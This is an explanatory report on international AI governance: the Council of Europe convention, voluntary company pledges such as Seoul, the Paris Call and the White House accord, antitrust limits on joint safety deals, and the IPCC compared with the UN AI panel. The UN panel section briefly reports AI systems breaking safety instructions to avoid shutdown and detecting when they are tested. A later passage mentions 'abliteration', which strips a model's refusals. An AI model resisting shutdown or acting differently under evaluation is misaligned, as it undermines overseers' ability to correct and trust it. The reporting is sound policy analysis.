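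Suppose Norway and Ukraine have both ratified the convention, it is in force, and a company sells the same software for ranking job applicants in Oslo and Kyiv. A private employer in each city uses the software and rejects a woman who suspects that it penalizes women.

Norway has promised to apply all the obligations to the company. Its law must therefore ensure that someone assesses and reduces the software's risks, protect people against discrimination, and give them an effective way to complain. If Norwegian law has no such remedy, Norway is in breach. Ukraine must also address the risk, but it could argue that its existing discrimination law, official guidance or a voluntary code is appropriate. If that law is good, the woman in Kyiv may be just as well protected. If it is not, other governments would find it much harder to show that Ukraine had broken the treaty than in Norway's case.

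Neither woman can sue the company under the convention itself. The company's duties depend on the customer as well as the country:

| Who uses the software | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer | Treaty obligations, through national law | "Other appropriate measures" |
| State employment office | Treaty obligations | Treaty obligations |

If Ukraine's state employment office buys the software, Ukraine has to apply the full convention to that use. The company could prepare a proper risk assessment for Norway and for public customers, and sell to private employers in Kyiv without one. But preparing one assessment for all customers would often be cheaper, and Norway's stricter rules would then raise standards in Ukraine, as long as the Norwegian market was worth keeping.

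Stoyanova has good reason to think the two options are hard to tell apart in practice. The treaty lets parties implement all its obligations through existing laws and administrative measures, so even Norway has considerable freedom. The declaration matters mainly because it sets the standard by which other parties can judge a state.

### Security, defence and research

Under Article 3, a party also need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, even when private contractors carry them out. Those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention covers ordinary police work. If a developer sells the same model to an intelligence agency and a hospital, the exemption covers only the agency's use.

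The convention does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the organisation's work. The treaty would not cover a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of AI, even if the United States ratified it. Ævarsdóttir proposed deleting the defence exemption and allowing security restrictions only where they were necessary, but governments kept the exemptions for both defence and national security.

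The third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a model in its data centre would normally be exempt, but not if it secretly tested a manipulative chatbot on the public. Once a company releases a system, the treaty also covers the system's design and development.

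It is less clear whether the convention covers a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own staff, as the leading laboratories now do for months. One could argue that the model is exempt because it is not available for use, or that it is covered because hundreds of employees use it every day. Even if the model is exempt, a dangerous test of it might be covered because it threatens the right to life. No court or conference has ruled on these questions, and a treaty meant for frontier developers would need to settle them in its text.

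The rapporteur also proposed, unsuccessfully, an article requiring states to protect whistleblowers who report harmful AI. It would have been the treaty's most direct help to individual researchers, who are often the only people able to see a problem inside a company.

### The case for a loose treaty

Negotiators chose a framework convention, which lays down broad principles and leaves states to work out the details, as the 1992 climate convention did. According to Stoyanova, a 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for this approach: detailed rules could be premature for a technology that was still changing, states would be more willing to accept general rules, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

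The first reason still holds. The committee finished its main work on the treaty before companies began selling agents that carry out long tasks unaided, and a list of technical requirements from 2022 would probably be useless now. Broad principles such as accountability still apply. The convention also lets its parties negotiate more specific agreements later, though climate negotiators took five years to get from their framework convention to binding limits.

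Stoyanova also argues that general wording need not mean weak duties. Parties must interpret the treaty consistently with human rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it decides cases. A person harmed by a company's AI could take a government to the court for failing to regulate it, and the judges could use the convention to decide what proper regulation requires. For the Council's 46 members, this may be the treaty's most important effect on companies. This effect would not extend to the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

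The EU's data protection supervisor disagreed during the talks, warning that such general provisions would lead each country to apply the treaty differently. He also objected that the treaty prohibits no use of AI outright. Each party must only assess for itself whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts the flexible principles as a strength but expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemption" is a little strong, since the clause obliges every state to act, but the prediction is reasonable because a state can meet that obligation by doing very little.

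### One ratification in two years

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Of its 21 signatories, only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council had announced no other ratification on its news pages by late November. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

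The European Parliament approved the EU joining the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In its declaration, the EU committed to using its AI Act to apply the treaty's obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory. This adds very little burden for companies, because the Act already binds them directly, including American developers that sell in Europe. The EU must also report to the treaty's other parties within two years of joining and regularly afterwards. If the EU later weakened the Act, it could amend its declaration to match, but would have to do so publicly.

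The EU's ratification may also have slowed the treaty down. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the EU should join alone, since the AI Act already covers the same ground. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed. They all belong to the Council of Europe, but the EU itself does not, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from Council members. With EU states not joining individually, those three must come from the Council's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed. The Budapest Convention, with the same threshold, had four ratifications at the same age, and three of those four countries are now in the EU. The Commission has said it would propose letting EU members join if the EU does not get 27 votes in the conference of the parties.

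The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh has a less technical explanation, reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. By signing, a government can show that it supports AI rules based on human rights without having to change its laws at once, because the text is loose. Ratification would start the conference of the parties, which cannot impose penalties but could gradually build shared expectations of what states must do. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial strength and security may not want that.

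Jimoh's description fits the United States best. American negotiators helped to loosen the rules on companies, and the government signed on the first day, but it has neither ratified the treaty nor declared what it would do about private developers. For now, its only duty as a signatory is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The description is less fair to small countries. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the treaty's flexibility and announced a review of national law before ratification. Such a review takes a small ministry a long time, even when the government intends to ratify.

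In October 2026 the Council of Europe also signed an agreement with Microsoft in Strasbourg, which it describes as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Daws (2026) adds that the agreement covers responsible technological development. It does not make Microsoft a party to the convention or change which national laws apply to the company. The Council of Europe's staff will also serve the conference that reviews how states deal with companies like Microsoft, so the organisation should disclose any money, staff or services that Microsoft provides.

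## Pledges that companies sign alongside governments

Governments spent two years negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention. Since 2023 they have also signed several joint pledges with AI companies, one of them about a week after the idea was first raised. Companies can sign these pledges themselves, and no parliament has to approve them, but a pledge's value depends on whether the signers keep it and whether anyone notices when they do not.

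### The Paris Call of 2018

Microsoft originally wanted a treaty. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in which states would promise not to attack companies or civilian infrastructure through computer networks in peacetime. An independent body would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible, and technology companies would stay neutral. No governments began negotiating such a treaty, and Microsoft's claim to neutrality became harder to defend after it helped Ukraine against Russian hackers in 2022.

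Microsoft did get a declaration that it could sign itself, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched in November 2018. Supporters of its nine principles agree, for example, to protect elections from interference, curb the spread of malicious software, and make digital products secure throughout their lives. They also agree to prevent companies from "hacking back", or breaking into an attacker's computers in response.

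More than 50 governments supported the call at its launch, including every EU member. The list has since grown to about 80 governments and more than 700 companies. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China have not joined.

Supporters do not report on what they have done, and no committee examines them. Hungary supported the call from the start and remained on the list after a politician from its governing party admitted in 2021 that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus, spyware that journalists had found on their phones. Academic work, such as Gorwa and Peez's *Big Tech Hits the Diplomatic Circuit* (2020), has dealt more with why Microsoft took up diplomacy than with whether signers changed their behaviour. An effect would be hard to measure, since several of the principles commit supporters only to cooperate. The call probably helped start later talks. In 2024 France and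 Britain opened a separate process on commercial hacking tools, which produced a code of practice for states a year later.

### What companies promised in Seoul

AI companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signers included the main American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. They agreed to assess their most advanced models for severe harms and to set thresholds at which a risk becomes "intolerable", according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit, a framework explaining how it would do this. France held that summit in February 2025.

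Most of the leading developers did so. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral AI, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signers missing from its list. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took six months to publish it.

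The governments at the AI Action Summit in France did not examine which companies had kept their commitments. In their statement, they praise the earlier summits but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there". A company that missed the deadline therefore faced bad publicity at most.

The thresholds are also weaker than they sound, because each company writes its own, chooses the tests and interprets the results. Suppose two companies test similar models and find that the share of novices who can complete one step in making a toxin rises from 10 to 20 percent with the model's help. The first company's threshold is "significant" help, so it holds its model back. The second company releases its model without breaking its pledge, because its threshold is help that a novice could not get in any other way.

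Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards already in place, arguing in part that a pause by one company would not help if others carried on. That argument is reasonable, but every signer could make it, so such promises are weakest when competition is most intense.

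No institution is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken a pledge it signed alongside governments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

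### Reporting to the OECD

The G7 group of rich democracies tried to make companies' promises easier to compare. In October 2023 it published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after that year's Hiroshima summit. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release, reporting their limits and protecting them from theft. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code.

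Participating companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, who inside the company is responsible for those risks, and how they label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online but does not audit them. About twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NTT, but Meta and xAI did not.

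Companies in the scheme all answer the same questions, unlike under the Seoul commitments, so a journalist or customer can see which ones gave vague answers. But a careless developer's report can be similar to a careful developer's if it is well written, and the developers that would look worst have a strong incentive not to take part.

### Scoring companies on their promises

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their pledges is about an earlier set, the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024. These included letting experts attack their models before release, developing ways to mark AI-generated content, and protecting unreleased models from theft.

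*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company against detailed criteria drawn from the commitments, based on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The worst results were for protecting model parameters from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

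These figures measure disclosure, so a company that guards its models well but never mentions it scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. This matters most for security, since companies have good reason not to publish their defences, and less for promises such as public reporting, which a company can only keep by publishing. The scores show that outsiders could confirm roughly half of what companies had promised, but the true rate of compliance may be higher.

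Promises to give governments access have been easier to check. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading developers would let governments test new models before release. Nearly six months later, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Several have since done so, which suggests that companies are more likely to keep a pledge when a particular agency is waiting for them to act.

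### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, most of them by video. It ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Seven weeks earlier, in September, France had stayed out of an appeal by leaders of more than twenty countries for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported.

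Accounts of who signed disagree. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest list:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

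The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and omits Sakana AI and the four civil society groups. All three countries sent leaders to the meeting, according to the French communiqué reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Dutch list of governments matches the list of leaders present, except for the American representative, so it probably shows who attended rather than who signed. The declaration remains open for more governments to join.

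The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). So three leading American AI companies accepted an international text that their own government had not. A treaty could have bound them at home only if the United States had joined it.

The signers used "commit" for some points and gentler verbs for others:

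| | What they committed to | What they only recognised or acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | The need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclosing what models can do and their known risks; supporting independent testing "where appropriate"; being able to shut down models they control | The danger of people stripping out a model's safeguards; the importance of internal rules that protect researchers |
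| All signers | A common framework for evaluating models; publishing results that are not sensitive; complying with national safety standards | The value of sharing information on serious incidents |

The researchers' organisations that signed take part in the shared framework and in information sharing but have no separate duties. Their signatures mostly add credibility to the text.

The most demanding promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but its effect depends on the country. In the EU, the AI Act already applies to these companies, so the promise adds little. The United States has no binding federal standards for advanced models, so there is little to comply with.

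Developers promise to support outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in a way consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders examine its models could argue that its existing practice is to refuse.

If a company that has signed discovers that an unreleased model it uses internally can break into well-defended computers, it should be able to switch the model off, since developers extended the shutdown promise to training and internal use. The Council of Europe's AI convention is less clear and may not cover such a model at all. The company has also promised to disclose what its models can do, but the promise sets no deadline, and the company could claim that it applies only after release. It has only recognised the value of warning governments, and the other signers cannot penalise it if it tells nobody.

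*International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) points out that French officials gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. The Paris text also sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak, and on this point it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least had a deadline and a promise not to build a model whose risks the company could not control. The Paris signers cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but repeat neither the deadline nor the promise.

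The shutdown promise covers only models within a developer's control, so it does not apply to copies of open-weight models. Several signers, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, release such models, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing them. They acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", in which someone edits a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but did not agree to any specific action to address it.

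The whistleblower promise is the best part of the declaration for individual researchers. Governments rejected a similar article while negotiating the Council of Europe's convention. They may have accepted this promise because it isn't binding, but an employee in Canada or Norway can now ask the government where the promised reporting channel is.

Governments can also have a financial stake in the companies that sign with them. Shortly before the meeting, Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, another signer, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. A government that part-owns a developer may be slow to accuse it of breaking a pledge.

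### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

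Companies wrote much of this pledge themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, where he discussed concerns about AI regulation with the Speaker of the House of Representatives (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). He then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and shared a draft with other executives. Huang helped recruit companies (NDTV, 2026, *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*).

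Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signers added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

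The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold its board committee's first meeting. The commitments are still voluntary, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

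These deadlines are more useful than anything in the Paris text, because by early January anyone can ask a company for its auditor's name. But a company could meet them all with a friendly auditor and a low standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as carbon-credit developers did. The "minimum" standards are also internal, so they could differ among the six companies.

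Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What competitors may not agree

A common limit would address the main weakness of these pledges, but companies that agreed to one would risk the antitrust accusation that the net-zero banks faced. Under the US Sherman Act of 1890, courts treat a deal between rivals to limit output as one of the worst restraints of trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

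Good intentions are a weak defense under US antitrust law for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that cheap engineering is dangerous. The Court held that nobody may justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

This strictness makes sense because rivals can also use safety as a cover for collusion. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard might similarly agree not to exceed it.

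A government's involvement does not remove the antitrust risk. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. The US Department of Justice opened an antitrust investigation and dropped it several months later.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The companies' leaders had publicly supported slowing AI development after an appeal that month by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The subscribers allege that this amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

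The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to give facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar statements by rivals do not necessarily show one. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, even if it would hurt other firms. But a weak suit still costs money and may discourage companies from talking to one another.

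The joint pledges of 2024 and 2026 mostly avoid the legal problem by asking each company to act alone. A promise to hire an auditor or publish test results does not limit what a company sells. The risk is greater in the regular meetings where the White House signers will set standards together, and in any later deal about when to train or release a model. Letting companies write their own thresholds, as the Seoul pledge does, is therefore partly a legal convenience, but it means that no two companies have the same limit.

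Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for one. A waiver would have some precedent in a 1950 defence law, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against antitrust claims. The US government used it in 2020 to coordinate companies supplying protective equipment during the pandemic. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption for AI but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for sharing warnings about dangerous models, but a joint pause would need either a waiver or a law that imposes the pause on everyone.

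### Do pledges lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters argue that pledges can prepare the way for law, and California offers the best example. Its 2025 act on advanced AI (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework much like those promised in Seoul. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Legislators could write the requirement quickly because most of these companies already had such a document. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the act to matter for the rest of the United States and other countries.

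California's SB 53 makes a company's pledge to follow its framework legally binding but no stricter, since the company still decides what the framework contains and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

Critics fear that a pledge gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the Paris declaration, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

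Research on other industries supports part of this worry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran survey experiments on environmental policy with members of the public, activists and officials, and found that modest voluntary steps by companies reduced support for stricter laws. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a safety programme that the American chemical industry set up after the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster in India. Its members did not cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies, and the programme then had no real penalties for members who did nothing.

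Neither study concerns AI, and not all AI companies have resisted regulation. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman said that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to SecurityWeek. But the American accord fits the critics' account better than the supporters'. It grew out of a conversation about the dangers of regulation, the president who signed it has resisted calls for new rules, and the signers did not say when or how it might become law.

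The effect of a pledge seems to depend on whether a legislature is already working on AI laws. California's legislature was, and it has continued. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws creating a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems (SB 813) and a state register of AI auditors (AB 1405). In November a panel of experts he had appointed recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The panel also recommended letting officials order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

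Of the panel's proposals, those on auditors go furthest beyond the White House accord. The panel wants the state to license auditors and withdraw licences from those that lose their independence, and it asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The legislature returns on 7 December and could take up the proposals before the auditors hired under the accord have issued any reports.

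## Scientists as advisers: the climate panel and the UN panel on AI

Auditors report on one company's models at a time, but governments negotiating a treaty also need an account of the whole subject that they can all accept. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has provided one for climate change since 1990, and in 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel for AI. The scientists on these panels have no vote on any treaty, so their influence depends on whether governments believe them.

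### How the climate panel picks its authors

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research. It recruits scientists to assess published research and does not pay them, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies.

Governments first agree on the outline of an IPCC report. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors (IPCC, 2013). A bureau elected by the governments chooses among the nominees and can add experts it knows from their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and a chapter should normally have two or more authors from developing countries. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies.

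These rules don't exclude company scientists. The bureau is supposed to consider experts from "relevant stakeholder and user groups", and a business association with observer status can nominate people. Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist at ExxonMobil, was a lead author of the chapter on emissions pathways in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. He shared the work with about ten others, and they relied mainly on published studies that reviewers could look up. An industry author therefore has less room to mislead than an industry lobbyist, but could still give too much space to technologies the employer sells. The IPCC requires authors to declare their interests to a committee, but unlike the ozone treaty's technical panel, it keeps the declarations confidential.

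### Approving a summary line by line

Governments "accept" the full text of an IPCC report without discussing its wording. They approve only the much shorter Summary for Policymakers line by line. De Pryck explains how this works in *Governmental Approval*, drawing partly on IPCC meetings she observed between 2014 and 2022.

Delegates meet for about a week, with the authors on a podium. They take up one sentence at a time, and any delegation can object or propose new wording. The authors say whether the new wording fits the underlying chapters. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they talk to the authors at the back of the room. If many are, a separate group meets under two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If delegates cannot agree, they can record the dissent in a footnote or the minutes, or drop the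 sentence. Governments cannot normally rewrite a finding without the authors' consent, but they can get it removed by refusing to agree to it.

De Pryck thinks most of the comments make the text clearer. Katharine Mach and colleagues, whose study Carnegie Science summarises, found that review usually made summaries longer. Delegates at the session mostly asked for fuller examples and more policy-relevant material, but politically sensitive passages sometimes got shorter. In one summary that the researchers followed through every draft, authors made most of the changes before the session opened.

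Governments can cut exactly what negotiators would find awkward from the climate panel's summaries. In 2014, the draft summary of its volume on reducing emissions included a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Several governments were then negotiating the Paris Agreement and did not want either in the summary. They cut the graph, and some authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers instead of one for them.

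In March 2023, delegates met in Switzerland to approve the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. Those from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat softened passages about both, according to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* recounts that Finland proposed a line at the same session calling fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear. Authors can sometimes resist such changes. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from another summary, the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached a compromise the next day.

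The IPCC (2024) argues that endorsement by governments gives its reports their authority. In theory, governments cannot dispute in treaty talks what their own delegates have approved. In 2018, however, the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. At that year's climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

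If governments approved a summary about AI in this way, it would probably lose any sentence comparing countries or developers by name. That would be a serious loss, since companies in two countries build almost all the leading models.

### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created an AI panel of 40 experts. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and the United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to the Inquirer, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people, giving some weight to governments'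 nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection had not been transparent (Euronews, 2026).

The UN panel on AI has light limits on company ties. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. Company employees can serve, although UN employees cannot, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific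 Panel*.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had suggested a stricter design, in which no one on the main committee would have direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have had an advisory council, and each working group could have included up to three experts with industry ties. This would have let the panel draw on companies' knowledge without giving their staff a say in its final conclusions.

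One co-chair of the UN panel on AI has to come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What the panel found

The UN panel's members wrote a preliminary report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They published it on 1 July 2026, and the first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel concluded that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Many tests no longer separate a good model from a better one, because models score almost full marks or have memorised the answers. Some models can tell when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments,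 systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and the members know of no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones. Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which clear proof of a danger may come too late for them to act on it.

The panel gave as much attention to countries that do not build AI. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Models also work poorly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. For example, machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" in Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

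The members also said they do not know how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or whether its productivity gains on single tasks will raise productivity across an economy. They counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence on whether any of them work. They did not address military AI because the General Assembly had excluded it.

### Independence, speed and company secrets

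The two panels differ most in how much control governments have over the text:

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists | A bureau that governments elect | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel itself |
| Time between full assessments | Six to seven years | One year |
| Members' declared interests | Confidential | Not published |

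The United Nations promises not to review or approve the AI panel's findings. This was a deliberate choice. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some guiding role, and richer countries fiercely opposed it. Almost everyone agreed that large technology companies should have no undue influence, yet Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Governments also have indirect influence over the panel, because the General Assembly can decide in 2027 whether it continues.

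*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for much more disclosure. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much they gave or on what conditions. Its report claims "broad consensus" without explaining how members settled disagreements or chose which risks to emphasise. The critics stress that none of this is evidence of capture, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. In the panel's defence, it had only three months, and the IPCC does not publish individual declarations of interest either. But the IPCC has detailed written procedures, while the AI panel has to create its own, and publishing 40 declarations would be an easy way to start.

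The AI panel is right to work faster than the IPCC. A report begun on the IPCC's schedule when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would come out in late 2028 at the earliest. But working faster means less checking. The IPCC's drafts go through two rounds of written comments before governments see the final version, and the AI panel has no comparable published procedure.

A third body, which Bengio also chairs, is a compromise between speed and government involvement. For the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate an adviser, but the experts who write it have full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

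Neither the climate panel nor the AI panel can make a company hand over information. That limit matters less for climate science, because independent researchers can measure the atmosphere. Exxon kept its scientist's 1977 warning to itself, but university researchers were reaching the same conclusion. Outsiders cannot study a model that its developer has not released, or learn of an incident inside a laboratory unless somebody reports it. The General Assembly asked the AI panel only to synthesise existing research, and its members found that even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

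Tucker and colleagues object that the panel then relied on the same kind of evidence for its own claims. They cite the panel's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. That estimate comes from METR, the non-profit evaluator, not a developer, but METR also needs developers' cooperation.

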